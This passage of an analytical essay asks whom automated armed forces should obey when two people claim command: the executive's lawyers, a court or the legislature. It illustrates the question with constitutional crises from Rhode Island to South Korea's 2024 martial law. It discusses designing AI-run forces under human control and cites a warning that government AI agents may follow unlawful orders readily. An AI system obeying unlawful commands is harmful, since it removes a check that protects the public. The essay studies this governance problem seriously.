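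These were preliminary rulings about troops whose commander nobody disputed. But they suggest a way to split the president's authority, by giving considerable weight to his account of the facts while someone else interprets the statute. An automated force could follow that division only if its designers had specified who would interpret the statute.

### Who tells the executive what the law is

Inside the US executive branch, the Attorney General or the Office of Legal Counsel, a small office in the Justice Department, usually settles legal questions. In *(Un)lawful Orders*, Ghiotto, a former military lawyer, cites the legal scholar Emily Berman, who describes the office's opinions as equivalent to binding precedent. These opinions are the law of the executive branch unless the Attorney General or the president overrules them. Ghiotto thinks the office mostly finds justifications for what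 presidents want to do.

Executive Order 14215, which Trump issued in February 2025 and the Federal Register (2025) printed as *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, makes the president's and the Attorney General's legal opinions "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". The order justifies presidential supervision on the ground that voters regularly elect the president and can hold him to account. Its definition of "employees" comes from a personnel statute, and it is unclear whether that includes uniformed troops. But a civilian official who writes the specification for an automated brigade seems very likely to count as an employee, and would then have to build in the president's and the Attorney General's reading of the law.

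Ghiotto's article begins with a president who loses an election, alleges fraud, fails in court and announces that he will stay. When protests grow, he invokes the Insurrection Act, a law on using troops at home, and names his opponent as the cause of the insurrection. Ghiotto asks whether the president could then order commandos to kill the opponent, and what the officers would do. He fears that many would obey. The order would have to pass through at least three people. Each would find a legal opinion attached, would know that military courts presume orders lawful unless they are plainly criminal, and could face a court-martial for guessing wrong.

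Suppose the president in the invented case obtains an opinion that fraud voided the election and that he remains in office until a new one. For Ghiotto's officers, such an opinion makes refusal harder. For a brigade bound by the executive's legal opinions, it would settle the matter. The software receives the speaker's message, looks up the controlling opinion, finds that her claim contradicts it and keeps the roads closed. The reasoning is circular, because the opinion binds the brigade only if he is still president, and he is still president only because the opinion says so. If the speaker appointed an attorney general of her own, who issued the opposite opinion, the brigade would need to know which attorney general was genuine, and it would be back where it started. (Whether a law-following AI may reject a president's reading of the law is a separate question.)

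The lawyers might refuse to write such an opinion. In January 2021 Trump considered installing an acting attorney general who supported his claims about the election he had lost. Steven Engel, who then headed the Office of Legal Counsel, and other senior officials said they would resign, and Trump dropped the idea. This is evidence against Ghiotto's gloomier predictions, but it concerns a handful of people whom a president can replace, and he would have more reason to replace them early under an encoded rule.

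### "All lawful purposes"

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, disagreed over much the same issue. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) recounts that in February the department demanded unrestricted access to Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation it had ordinarily reserved for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. Claude was already so deeply embedded in classified systems that the military kept using it in the strikes on Iran.

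"All lawful purposes" is a limit if somebody outside the Pentagon decides what is lawful. In practice, the department's lawyers would decide first, and they must follow the Attorney General's opinions. Anthropic's two exceptions would have applied whatever the lawyers concluded, which is presumably why the two sides could not treat the difference as mere wording.

The Pentagon's side deserves a hearing because nobody elected Anthropic, and a government that lets a supplier decide what its forces may do has given away part of its command. Abiri credits the company with resisting more forcefully than any of its rivals had, but still thinks such questions belong to legislatures, treaties and the public rather than to one chief executive's moral fortitude. Anthropic's published principles for Claude would not have settled the matter either. They compare Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire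 on peaceful protesters, but the company acknowledged that the principles did not necessarily apply to models it supplied to the military.

### The friction that AI removes

Presidents have never had as much control as the law seems to give them. Rozenshtein, who once worked in the Justice Department, recalls Harry Truman's prediction that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and find that nothing happened. Millions of employees misread instructions, delay them or never hear of them. Rozenshtein argues that AI could end these failures. Developers could train a model on a president's speeches, orders and posts, then use it to check every government memo against his wishes. The president would in effect have an opinion on everything, including matters he had never thought about.

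Rozenshtein worries that this friction may be part of what has kept the country from tyranny. The lecture is a forecast, and it mentions only briefly the drawback that friction also frustrates presidents who are carrying out what people voted for. For disputed commands, however, the argument seems right. The rule "obey the president" has been tolerable partly because people obeyed it imperfectly. Encoding it in machines would give presidents more obedience than any army ever has, so the rule's good record with human soldiers is weak evidence that it would be safe with machines.

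### Judging one's own cause

Kelsen objected that Schmitt's president would be ruling on disputes to which he was a party. That objection applies fully when the dispute is over the president's own office, and the historical record supports it. The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *Polarization versus Democracy* (2019), found that elected incumbents were responsible for about four in five democratic breakdowns since 2000, whereas military coups had once been the more common cause. John Chin, Joseph Wright and David Carter, who compiled a historical dictionary of coups, counted 148 attempted self-coups between 1946 and 2020, 38 of them in democracies.

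Such totals depend on definitions. *Incumbent Takeovers* (2023), by Alexander Baturo and Jakob Tolstrup, combines earlier lists that used different names and criteria, and counts events in which a ruling executive significantly reduces the constraints on his own power. Many of those happen slowly, through new laws and friendly appointments, and never produce two conflicting orders, so a rule about arbiters would not stop them.

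An automated brigade that always obeys the sitting executive is very hard for a general to turn against the government. That protection is valuable. In Niger in 2023, the elected president's own guard overthrew him. But the same brigade would do nothing to stop an incumbent who wants to hold on to power, and in recent decades democracies have ended that way more often than through coups.

The other institutions have interests too, as defenders of the executive can point out. The speaker becomes president if her claim succeeds. Judges owe their seats to politicians and may enlarge their own powers, as the Reichsgericht did in 1925. Generals have budgets and careers to protect. So no institution wins merely by being disinterested. But some interests are larger than others. A judge who rules on a disputed presidency usually keeps the same job whichever way the case goes, while the president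 is deciding whether he keeps his, and perhaps whether he faces prosecution.

A fixed end date would remove some of the danger. The US Constitution ends a president's term at noon on 20 January, and an automated force could apply that rule by checking a clock, regardless of any legal opinion. This would prevent a president who lost an election from keeping command after the term ended. It would not settle a dispute in the middle of a term, and someone else would still have to tell the force who the new president was.

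## The case for obeying the courts

When two people both claim the presidency, someone else has to decide which of them holds it, and in many countries judges already do this. If the armed forces had to obey the courts, the brigade outside the parliament would follow the ruling of one court, named in advance by law. Lawyers for the president and the speaker would argue over the succession law, and the judges would publish their decision with reasons. The brigade's software would then check the judges' signatures and accept orders from the person they named.

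### Judgment without force

The classic argument for trusting judges is that they have little power of their own. In *The Federalist 78* (1788), Hamilton wrote that the executive controls armed force and the legislature controls money, whereas courts have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and depend on the executive even to carry out their rulings. He thought judges could therefore safely decide whether legislators had exceeded their powers. In his account, legislators are the people's agents and the constitution contains the people's instructions, so it would be odd to let the agents decide what their instructions allow. He also wanted judges to keep their posts for as long as they behaved well, because a judge who needs reappointment has a reason to please whoever grants it.

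Much of this carries over to a disputed command. Judges regularly decide questions like whether a term has expired or whether a vote reached the required majority. Both claimants get a hearing and the loser gets written reasons, which should help police, civil servants and allied governments accept the result. The judges also don't take command of the troops themselves after they rule.

Courts suit some disputes better than others. Judges have no special skill in telling whether a president has recovered from a stroke, though they can hear evidence from doctors. When two governments have claimed the same country, judges have often been reluctant to choose between them.

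### Two governments in Rhode Island

In 1841 Rhode Island was still governed under a royal charter from 1663, and generally only men who owned land could vote. After failing to get the legislature to change this, campaigners held their own convention and drafted a constitution, which they said a clear majority of the state's men approved in a vote. In May 1842 their governor, Thomas Dorr, and a new legislature took office. The charter government refused to leave and declared martial law. Its militiamen broke into the house of one of Dorr's supporters, Martin Luther, who sued them for trespass. Whether the militiamen had broken the law seemed to depend on which government had been the lawful one.

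In *Luther v. Borden* the U.S. Supreme Court declined to decide that for itself. Chief Justice Roger Taney argued that a state court could not even take up the question. Its judges get their authority from the government that appointed them, and if they found that a rival had displaced it, theirs "would cease to be a court". By deciding anything at all, they affirm the government they belong to. (Dorr's side had appointed the state's existing superior court judges to posts under the new constitution, so both governments claimed the same bench.)

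A federal court did not depend on either government, but it would have struggled with the evidence. To find out whether a majority had approved the new constitution, it would have had to establish who was entitled to vote, and it had no power to order a census. Juries would have decided the facts, so one might have found for Dorr's constitution and the next against it. Taney, whose own opinion came seven years after the events, asked how long the people of Rhode Island would have had to wait to learn which government they were living under.

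Taney also held that the choice belonged to the political branches, meaning the president and also Congress, when it admits a state's senators and representatives. He thought ordinary court proceedings "utterly unfit for the crisis".

These reasons are less of an obstacle today than they look. Election officials now keep registers and counts that a court can inspect. Taney also conceded that Congress could have let a court decide when the federal government should step in, so his opinion doesn't rule out a law that names a court as arbiter. Justice Levi Woodbury, who dissented about martial law but agreed with the others on this point, raised an objection that would still apply under such a law. He wrote that voters can correct a political body's mistake at the next election, but correcting a court's might take a revolution. He warned that making judges the final arbiters of political disputes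 would create "a new sovereign power" whose members held office for life and answered to almost nobody.

### The general who ignored the chief justice

Twelve years later, Taney did rule against an army. On 25 May 1861, early in the American Civil War, soldiers took John Merryman from his bed in Maryland and locked him in Fort McHenry on suspicion of treason. The next day Taney, acting without the rest of the Supreme Court, ordered the fort's commander, General George Cadwalader, to produce the prisoner and justify holding him. As *Ex parte Merryman* (1861) records, a colonel came to court instead, with a letter saying the president had authorised the general to suspend the right to such hearings. Taney sent a marshal to bring in the general for contempt. The marshal sent in his card at the fort's outer gate, and a messenger told him there was no answer.

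Taney excused the marshal from trying again, since the marshal could never have raised a force to match the garrison. Taney then wrote an opinion stating that only Congress could suspend the right and sent it to President Abraham Lincoln, noting that he had met "a force too strong for me to overcome". According to the National Constitution Center's *Lincoln and Taney’s great writ showdown*, Lincoln did not respond directly and did not confront him until an address on 4 July.

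Lawyers usually cite the case, fairly, as proof that courts are weak, but Taney also acted quickly. He issued his order the day after the arrest and declared the detention unlawful two days later. That would be too slow for a brigade that needs an answer in minutes, but a dispute over a clear point of law needn't take the three months that the Leipzig judges took to decide the Prussian case.

### When the coup has already succeeded

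Judges have faced a harder version of the question after coups. Someone the new rulers have jailed or taxed asks a court to declare the regime's decrees void, and the court has to decide whether the old constitution is still in force.

In *The State v. Dosso and Another* (1958), Pakistan's Supreme Court upheld President Iskander Mirza's annulment of the constitution within three weeks of the event. Chief Justice Muhammad Munir drew on Kelsen, who had taught that a legal system rests on a basic assumption that people ought to follow the constitution that is actually established and effective. If a revolution replaces the constitution and people obey the new one, the assumption then applies to that one. Munir therefore judged the annulment by "the efficacy of the change". This was an odd use of Kelsen, who had wanted a court to protect the constitution from presidents. Kelsen's defenders reply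 that he was explaining how legal scholars make sense of a revolution, and that he never told judges to approve one.

Mirza's rule did not stay effective for long. *The Case That Stopped a Coup?* (Williams, 2003), a lecture on coups and the courts, notes that Mirza fell the day after the ruling. The army chief, Ayub Khan, replaced him.

The same court overruled *Dosso* in 1972, when Asma Jilani challenged her father's detention under martial law. The judges held that a court cannot recognise a usurper, because its own powers come from the constitution that the usurper has overthrown. Under the doctrine of necessity, it may only excuse emergency measures needed to preserve the existing order. But the ruling took less courage than it sounds, because the usurper it condemned, General Yahya Khan, had lost power four months earlier. Later judges also applied the doctrine broadly. In 1977 the court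 used it to uphold General Zia-ul-Haq's coup, and Williams suggests that the judges stretched it too far in 2000, when they let General Pervez Musharraf amend the constitution.

Lord Reid came closest to addressing disputed command in *Madzimbamuto v. Lardner-Burke* (1968). Ian Smith's white-minority government in Rhodesia had declared independence from Britain in 1965, and a challenge to one of its detentions reached the Privy Council in London, then the highest court of appeal for many British territories. Reid accepted that a coup government may become lawful once it is secure, but he thought the position "very different" while two rivals were still contending for power. If the coup government were already lawful at that stage, the ousted government would be rebelling against the lawful ruler by trying to regain power. Britain was still trying to regain control of Rhodesia, so Reid held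 that Smith's government was unlawful even after nearly three years in control. The London judges could not enforce their ruling against Smith, and he governed for roughly another decade.

According to Williams, Fiji's judges were the first to rule against a usurper who still controlled their own country's government. In May 2000 gunmen took Fiji's prime minister, Mahendra Chaudhry, hostage in parliament. Ten days later the head of the armed forces, Commodore Bainimarama, took power and declared the constitution abolished. He later installed a civilian government. Chandrika Prasad, a farmer whom attackers had driven off his land, asked the High Court to declare that the constitution was still in force. Justice Anthony Gates did so, reasoning that the commodore had only meant to deal with the emergency, a reading that Devpolicy Blog's *The sad death of Fiji’s 1997 constitution* calls generous.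 The government appealed the ruling, although it could have ignored it.

Prasad won again in the Fiji Court of Appeal, in *Republic of Fiji Islands v Prasad* (2001), although the judges had no doubt that Bainimarama had wanted to abolish the constitution. They kept the effectiveness test but made it much harder to pass. A coup government had to prove, to a high standard, that it had no rival and that people obeyed because they accepted it and not out of fear. The fact that tax and land officials had kept working proved little. A rival didn't need an army, and it was enough that Chaudhry and his ministers were willing to return to office. The government failed the test. It had held power for only about seven months and had severely restricted protest, and Prasad's side filed five volumes of affidavits to show that people did not support it.

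The government said it would respect the judgment, and it resigned. But very little power changed hands. The judges had found the presidency vacant and declared that the vice-president could act as president in the meantime. The vice-president under the old constitution was Josefa Iloilo, already the coup government's interim president. He dissolved Parliament without recalling it and reappointed the same ministers as caretakers. Their leader, Laisenia Qarase, formed a government after the election that followed. An automated force that fully obeyed the ruling would have kept taking orders from the same head of state.

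Williams, who had been one of Prasad's lawyers, hoped in 2003 that the case would discourage future plotters. Bainimarama staged another coup in December 2006. Gates, by then acting chief justice, led the panel that upheld the resulting government in *Qarase v. Bainimarama* (2008). The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in April 2009. According to the IACL-AIDC Blog's *Landmark and Limitations* (2019), the president responded by abolishing the constitution and dismissing every judge. The 2001 judgment had worked, to the extent it did, because the losing side had agreed to accept it. Australia and New Zealand, Fiji's main trading partners, had pressed for that result.

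### Why the effectiveness test can't guide the forces

These cases pose a problem for the view that automated forces should obey the courts. Suppose a court recognises whichever claimant people obey, and the forces obey whichever claimant the court recognises. Whom people obey depends heavily on the forces. If the court names the president, the brigade keeps the roads closed, the ministries comply and people obey him. If it names the speaker, the brigade goes home and people obey her. Either ruling would make itself correct, so the test gives the judges no reason to prefer one. Waiting to see who prevails would not help, because the brigade would be waiting for the court's ruling.

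The Fijian version of the test partly avoids this because the judges look for signs of public acceptance, such as elections, as well as control of the streets. But this evidence takes months to gather, and a frightened public may not provide it.

Judges would do better to ignore effectiveness and ask only which claimant holds office under the constitution that created their court. The Pakistani judges took roughly this view in 1972. So did Justice Fieldsend in Rhodesia. Williams quotes him as writing that a court is "not a creature of Frankenstein" that can destroy its maker. Forces can use such an answer because it doesn't depend on who is winning.

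Prasad's lawyers argued for this position and the Fijian judges rejected it. Under it, no revolution could ever become lawful, however good its cause. Williams would let courts recognise a revolution that had overthrown a tyrant, or one that had succeeded so long ago that denying it would be futile. The strict view does limited harm when the forces are human, because soldiers can change sides and successful revolutionaries appoint new judges. But an automated force bound to the old court might go on fighting a revolution that nearly everyone supported. Filan's worry about illegal secession also applies here.

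The strict view also doesn't help if each government has its own supreme court. The forces would need a list of particular judges and their keys from before the split, and a president who had already packed the court would benefit from that list.

### Malawi and Honduras

Courts have a better record when all sides accept the constitution and disagree only about who won. In May 2019 Malawi's electoral commission declared President Peter Mutharika re-elected, although someone had altered many of the tally sheets with correction fluid. Two losing candidates sued. In February 2020 five judges annulled the election, ordered a new one within 150 days and held that the winner needed more than half the votes. The country's highest court upheld the ruling in May. The opposition leader Lazarus Chakwera won the new vote in June with about 59 per cent, and Mutharika left office.

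The Malawian judges needed protection. A wealthy banker tried to bribe them, and days before the new election the government tried to send the chief justice on leave until he retired, which lawyers went to court to stop. The judges travelled to court under military escort and wore bulletproof vests, so the army was protecting judges who were about to rule against its own commander-in-chief. An automated escort that always obeyed the president could have left them unguarded if he had told it to. Any plan to make a court the arbiter has to cover the judges' safety before they rule, as well as obedience afterwards. The judges also took more than eight months to rule, and Mutharika governed throughout.

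Honduras is a harder case. President Manuel Zelaya planned a poll for 28 June 2009 on a proposal that could have led to a new constitution, and his opponents suspected that he wanted to escape the ban on re-election. Courts ruled the poll illegal. When the head of the armed forces refused to help run it, Zelaya dismissed him, and the Supreme Court reinstated him a day later. The court then issued a secret warrant for Zelaya's arrest and ordered the army to carry it out. Early on the day of the poll, soldiers seized him at home and flew him to Costa Rica. Congress accepted a resignation letter that Zelaya called a forgery and made its own leader, Roberto Micheletti, president.

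Defenders of the judges can say that Zelaya was defying court orders, and that the judges had the means of enforcement that Taney lacked. But the warrant was only for his arrest, and the constitution forbade exiling Honduran citizens. The army's chief lawyer admitted that flying Zelaya out of the country had been a crime, though he thought it justified. No foreign government recognised Micheletti. In 2011 the country's truth commission concluded that there had been a coup, but also faulted Zelaya for disregarding the courts.

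An automated force might have done better in one respect, by following the warrant exactly and bringing Zelaya before a judge. But it would have arrested an elected president on a secret order, with nobody in the chain of command able to object. The case suggests that an arbiter court should be limited to declaring an order void or naming the lawful commander, without telling the forces whom to seize or where to go. South Korea's Constitutional Court, for instance, removed a president in 2025 without directing any troops, though the legislature had to impeach him first.

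### If rulings carried themselves out

An automated garrison at Fort McHenry that obeyed the courts would have checked Taney's signature and handed over the prisoner. Programming armed forces to obey a court when command is disputed would give that court a power to enforce its orders that no court has had before.

One argument for making automated forces obey the courts is that automation may otherwise leave courts weaker than they are now. A judgment takes effect today because enough officials respect it, and automation would replace many of those officials. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) warns that government AI agents may follow unlawful orders much more readily than human employees do, unless developers design them to obey the law. If automated forces aren't built to respect judgments, courts may have even less influence over them than the modest influence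 they have over human soldiers.

But Hamilton trusted judges because they were weak, so his argument can't justify a court that controls an army. He warned in the same essay that liberty would have "every thing to fear" from a union of the courts with either other branch. He was thinking of judges who depended on a president or a legislature. A court whose rulings moved armed vehicles would itself hold part of the executive's power, and Woodbury's worry about a new sovereign would be much harder to dismiss.

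Self-executing rulings would also remove people's ability to disregard an absurd or terrible judgment. Taney also wrote *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), which held that Black Americans could not be citizens and that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories. In 1862, though no court had overruled the decision, Congress banned slavery in the territories and Lincoln's attorney general advised that free Black people born in the United States were citizens. Few people today would want machines to have enforced *Dred Scott* until a court overruled it. But Lincoln's government used the same freedom to keep Merryman in his cell, and a rule that prevented officials from doing that would also prevent them from ignoring a judgment like *Dred Scott*.

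No court has been able to count on obedience, so nobody knows how judges would behave if they could. They might take on disputes that they now avoid, like the one the Supreme Court declined to decide in *Luther v. Borden*. They might also become more timid, knowing that a badly worded order could send vehicles to the wrong place.

The wording of judgments would certainly matter more with automated forces, because judges write for readers who can fill gaps. The Leipzig court divided the government of Prussia between Braun and the commissioner, and officials worked out how to govern under that arrangement. The Fijian court declared that parliament still existed and left others to decide whether it would meet. An automated brigade could not act on either judgment until someone had translated it into instructions, and that person would then have some of the court's power without having to hold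 a public hearing.

A court directing automated forces would therefore need to rule in a fixed form, perhaps by naming one person from the line of succession and setting a date when the ruling expires unless the judges renew it. The expiry date would restore a little of the lost check on absurd rulings, because the judges would have to repeat such a ruling after seeing how the country had reacted to it. It would not help a brigade that receives two contradictory orders before anyone has filed a case.

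## The case for obeying the legislature

Members of an assembly can meet and vote on their own initiative, without waiting for anyone to file a case, and a vote is simple for a brigade to check. In a parliament of 300, the software would look for valid signatures from 151 members, and anyone could verify the same list afterwards. Under this rule, the speaker's message in the invented case would have no effect by itself, because she is only one member. The brigade would keep obeying the president until a majority had signed.

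The size of an assembly also protects it. A plotter who wants a false vote has to bribe or frighten more than a hundred people from different parties and districts, and some of them will probably talk. The opposition sits in the same chamber and can watch the count.

The English philosopher John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that whoever makes laws for others must be superior to them, so an executive who only carries out the laws is subordinate to the legislature. He thought a ruler who used force to stop the legislature from meeting was at war with the people, who could resist him by force. But Locke wrote before there were elected presidents, who can also claim to speak for the people.

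### Two mandates from the same voters

The political scientist Juan Linz gave the best-known account of this problem in *The Perils of Presidentialism* (1990). In a presidential system, voters elect the president and the assembly separately, usually for fixed terms. If the two disagree, each can cite its own election, and neither can easily remove the other. Linz concluded that no democratic principle determines which one represents the people. A constitution may provide a procedure, but he expected voters to find it too legalistic to be very persuasive. He added that armies had often been tempted to step in as mediators. John Carey's review of the later debate notes that many Latin American countries were returning to civilian rule after long periods under the military when Linz wrote, and that Linz recommended parliamentary constitutions.

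In a parliamentary system, voters elect only the assembly, and the government stays in office as long as the assembly tolerates it. If the two are in conflict, a vote of no confidence shows which one prevails. Germany's parliament can remove a chancellor this way only by electing a successor in the same vote, so the result also identifies the new head of government and gives an automated force a very clear answer about whom to obey.

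Donald Horowitz, another political scientist, replied that Linz had drawn too heavily on Latin America and had attacked a caricature of presidential government. He pointed to Nigeria and Sri Lanka, where presidents had to win support across ethnic groups, and to parliamentary governments in Africa that had collapsed. Linz (1990) denied having built a "straw-man", and said he had studied many presidential systems and considered the United States quite exceptional. But he conceded that he had left out the many varieties of parliamentary government and the systems that mix parliamentary and presidential rule. In a 2007 book, José Antonio Cheibub argued that presidential democracies fail more often than parliamentary ones because they tend to arise in countries where the military has previously ruled, not because of how they divide power.

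Parliamentary systems can also produce rival claims. In Australia in 1975, the upper house blocked the budget of Prime Minister Gough Whitlam, who had the support of the lower house. The governor-general, the Queen's representative, replaced Whitlam with the opposition leader. The lower house voted no confidence in the new prime minister that afternoon, but the governor-general dissolved parliament anyway. An automated force ordered to obey "the legislature" would have needed rules for which chamber counted, and whether that chamber's vote still mattered once the governor-general had decided to dissolve parliament.

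These replies weaken Linz's claim that presidential systems are especially fragile, but they don't supply the missing principle. A force can do without that principle if the constitution contains a clear rule. The public may not accept the result, however, and Linz's pessimism is harder to dismiss on that point.

### Russia, 1993

In 1993 Russia still had its Soviet-era constitution, which legislators had amended hundreds of times. Its parliament had a Congress of more than a thousand deputies and a smaller standing body, the Supreme Soviet, which the Congress chose from its own members. Voters had elected the Congress in 1990 and President Boris Yeltsin in 1991, and the two had been fighting over economic reform and a new constitution. In a referendum in April 1993, about 59 per cent of voters expressed confidence in Yeltsin.

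On 21 September Yeltsin issued a decree dissolving both bodies and calling elections for a new parliament. The constitution gave him no such power, and under one of its clauses a president who used his powers to dissolve an elected body lost them immediately. Yeltsin argued in the decree that Russia's security mattered more than formal obedience to contradictory rules written by the legislature, which is close to Schmitt's argument from the exception. The Constitutional Court ruled against him that night by nine votes to four. Shortly after midnight the Supreme Soviet declared his powers at an end and swore in the vice-president, Alexander Rutskoi, who appointed a defence minister of his own.

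The full Congress met two days later to confirm this. By most accounts fewer than the required two-thirds of deputies came, and the Congress reached that share by cancelling the seats of some who had stayed away. Yeltsin's government cut off the parliament building's electricity and telephones and put a police cordon around it. On 3 October Rutskoi's supporters broke through the cordon and, with his encouragement, attacked the mayor's office and the television centre. The next morning army tanks shelled the parliament. Nearly 150 people died in the fighting, by the official count. Yeltsin suspended the court, and in December voters approved a constitution with a much stronger presidency.

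A force that obeyed the legislature would have changed commanders once the Supreme Soviet voted, within hours of the decree, or two days later if its designers had required a vote of the full Congress. The Constitutional Court's ruling would have supported the change, and no tanks would have fired on the parliament. But Rutskoi could have sent the force to the television centre on 3 October. He would have been acting for an assembly that two-thirds of those voting in April had wanted to replace early, so the force might have had to impose him on a hostile public.

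### Peru, 2019 and 2022

Peru has one of the mixed systems that Linz left out. Voters elect the president, but Congress can bring down the cabinet, and under Article 134 of the constitution the president may dissolve Congress if it has refused its confidence to two cabinets. Congress had already refused confidence once, in 2017, under the previous president. On 30 September 2019, President Martín Vizcarra's prime minister asked for a vote of confidence tied to a bill on how Congress chose judges for the Constitutional Tribunal. Congress chose a judge before voting its confidence. Vizcarra treated this as a second refusal in practice and dissolved Congress.

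That evening 86 of the 130 members voted to suspend Vizcarra and swore in the vice-president, Mercedes Aráoz, as acting president. The heads of the armed forces and police met Vizcarra and backed him. Aráoz gave up her claim the next day, and police kept members out of the building. In January 2020 the Tribunal upheld the dissolution by four votes to three.

On 7 December 2022 President Pedro Castillo also announced that he was dissolving Congress, a few hours before it was due to vote on removing him. He said he would rule by decree until a new Congress met. This time Congress had not denied confidence to two cabinets. Ministers resigned, and the armed forces and police announced that they would not support unconstitutional acts. Congress removed Castillo about two hours after his speech, with 101 votes, and swore in the vice-president, Dina Boluarte. Castillo's own police escort arrested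 him on the way to the Mexican embassy. In November 2025 a court sentenced him to more than eleven years in prison for conspiracy to commit rebellion.

A force that always obeyed the legislature would have accepted Boluarte as president on the afternoon of 7 December 2022, much as Peru's human commanders did. But it would also have accepted Aráoz on the evening of 30 September 2019. Three months later, after the political contest was over, a narrow majority of the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that Congress had already been lawfully dissolved that evening. The two cases differ mainly in whether the president had met Article 134's conditions for dissolving Congress. Congress is badly placed to judge that, since its own survival depends on the answer.

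### South Korea, 2024 to 2026

South Korea's constitution places the legislature's mandate above the president's on the question of ending martial law. A president who declares martial law must notify the National Assembly without delay, and must lift it if a majority of all the Assembly's members request it (Library of Congress, 2024). President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024, complaining that the opposition majority in the Assembly was paralysing his government.

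Yoon's plan depended on preventing the vote. In *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, which removed him from office, the Constitutional Court found that he had told the special forces commander and others that there seemed to be no quorum yet, and to break down the doors and drag people out. Police blockaded the grounds, so some members climbed the wall and others never got in. The defence minister had military counterintelligence trace fourteen people, including the speaker, so that soldiers could arrest them if necessary. At about 1 a.m. the 190 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law.

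The troops' response was mixed. Speaker Woo Won-shik called on them to leave, and according to Khaosod English's *South Korean Parliament Votes to Defy President* (2024), witnesses saw soldiers and police leaving the grounds. But military officials announced that martial law would stand until the president lifted it, according to ABS-CBN's *South Korean military says martial law will remain until lifted by president* (2024). Lake's *YTN-Def Min Says Martial Law Remains In Place Until Pres. Lifts It* cited a Korean newspaper's report that soldiers still inside the Assembly had laid down their gear and were waiting for orders.

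The officials had a legal argument, because under the constitution the Assembly's vote obliges the president to lift martial law but does not itself lift it. Asia Business Daily's *National Assembly Approves 'Martial Law Lift Proposal'* noted that the president still had to go through the Cabinet. Yoon then announced that he had withdrawn the troops but could not yet lift martial law because too few ministers had arrived for a Cabinet quorum, according to Michigan Public's *South Korea's president says he will lift his martial law declaration* (2024). The Cabinet met and lifted it at 4:30 a.m.

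An automated force that obeyed the Assembly would have withdrawn at 1 a.m., while one that followed the officials' reading of the law could have stayed for another three and a half hours. Before 1 a.m., both would have been taking Yoon's orders. The Constitutional Court credited the speed of the vote to citizens who resisted and to the "passive performance of duties by the military and police". Machines that carried out the blockade efficiently might have kept the 151st member outside. If so, the force would have prevented the vote it was designed to obey. The brigade outside the parliament in the invented case would be in the same position.

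Yoon also stayed commander-in-chief for ten days after martial law ended. The Assembly's first attempt to impeach him, on 7 December, failed because most of his party stayed away and only 195 members took part, short of the 200 votes needed. A second motion passed on 14 December with 204 votes, which suspended Yoon and made Prime Minister Han Duck-soo acting president. The court removed Yoon 111 days later, with all eight judges voting for removal. Hong notes in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that removal needed six votes, that one of the nine seats was vacant, and that two judges were about to retire. A force that followed the Assembly would have switched to Han on 14 December, without waiting for the court.

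The criminal courts have since treated the operation as a serious crime. In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. A verdict on his appeal is due on 26 January 2027 (Hwang, 2026, *Two years after martial law*). A separate seven-year sentence, now final, covers denying Cabinet members their right to deliberate, falsifying the proclamation afterwards, and using presidential guards to resist arrest (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). In November the Supreme Court ordered a retrial for Han, but held that his actions after the declaration counted as taking part in the insurrection. Those actions included discussing how to blockade the Assembly (Xinhua, 2026, *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial*).

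On 4 December 2026 an appeals court reduced Yoon's prison sentence for sending drones into North Korea from 30 years to 23. It found that he had hoped to provoke an attack that would justify martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). A rule of obeying the Assembly would not have stopped those flights, because the Assembly had no reason to vote on an operation it didn't know about. The sentences should make human officers think harder about such orders. They can't deter a drone, so they would have to deter the people who send its orders or write its software.

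### Blocking a majority or manufacturing one

South Korea's threshold is a majority of all members, so a plotter can block a vote by keeping enough of them away. Counting only the members present would be worse, because an automated force would then obey the majority of whichever members the plotter let in. In December 1648, Colonel Thomas Pride stood with soldiers at the door of the English House of Commons and used a list to turn away members who wanted to negotiate with the king. The members he let in later set up the court that condemned Charles I.

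Designers could forbid the force to bar members from the chamber or detain them, whoever gives the order. The ban would apply before any vote, which is when Yoon's troops did most of their damage. Members could also vote remotely with individual keys. Many parliaments allowed some form of remote voting during the Covid-19 pandemic. This would make a blockade less useful, but a plotter could steal keys or hold members' families at gunpoint, and colleagues would not be in the room to notice.

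A complete and honest count can still leave the result in dispute. On 27 December 2024 the South Korean Assembly impeached Han as well, by 192 votes. The speaker ruled that 151 were enough because Han was a prime minister. Han's supporters said he was acting president, so the motion needed 200. Han stepped aside and the finance minister, Choi Sang-mok, took over. In March the Constitutional Court put Han back in office, although most of its judges accepted the lower threshold. So for three months, a procedural ruling by the speaker determined who was acting commander-in-chief. This mattered because Han had refused to appoint three judges to the court trying Yoon, and Choi appointed two of them.

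A president can also create a second assembly. Venezuela's government did this in 2017, before the country had rival presidents, and the new body took over the powers of the opposition-controlled one. A force could keep a register of members from the last undisputed election, but it would go out of date. In Peru in 2019, it would have listed people who had just lost their seats.

The most serious worry is that the majority wants power for itself. James Madison warned in *Federalist* No. 48 (1788) that legislatures tend to draw all power into their "impetuous vortex". In November 2020 Peru's Congress voted to remove Vizcarra, and its leader, Manuel Merino, became president. Merino resigned after five days of mass protests in which two young men died. With an automated force behind him, he might have stayed in office. South Korea's Constitutional Court partly blamed the Assembly for the conflict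 with Yoon, because it had proposed 22 impeachment motions during his term. But the court held that this came nowhere near justifying martial law.

If a simple majority of the legislature could redirect the army, it could bypass the two-thirds vote that many constitutions require to remove a president. An automated force should therefore require the same majority that the constitution requires for removal, and preferably not accept a commander who sat in the assembly that voted. The speaker in the hypothetical case would fail the second condition, although the succession law may well name her as successor.

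As with a court, it would be safer to let a majority cancel orders but not issue them. The Korean clause comes close to this, since it lets the Assembly demand an end to martial law but gives it no troops to direct. Even this power could do harm in wartime if a frightened or bribed majority recalled forces the country needed. The power might therefore have to be limited to deployments at home.

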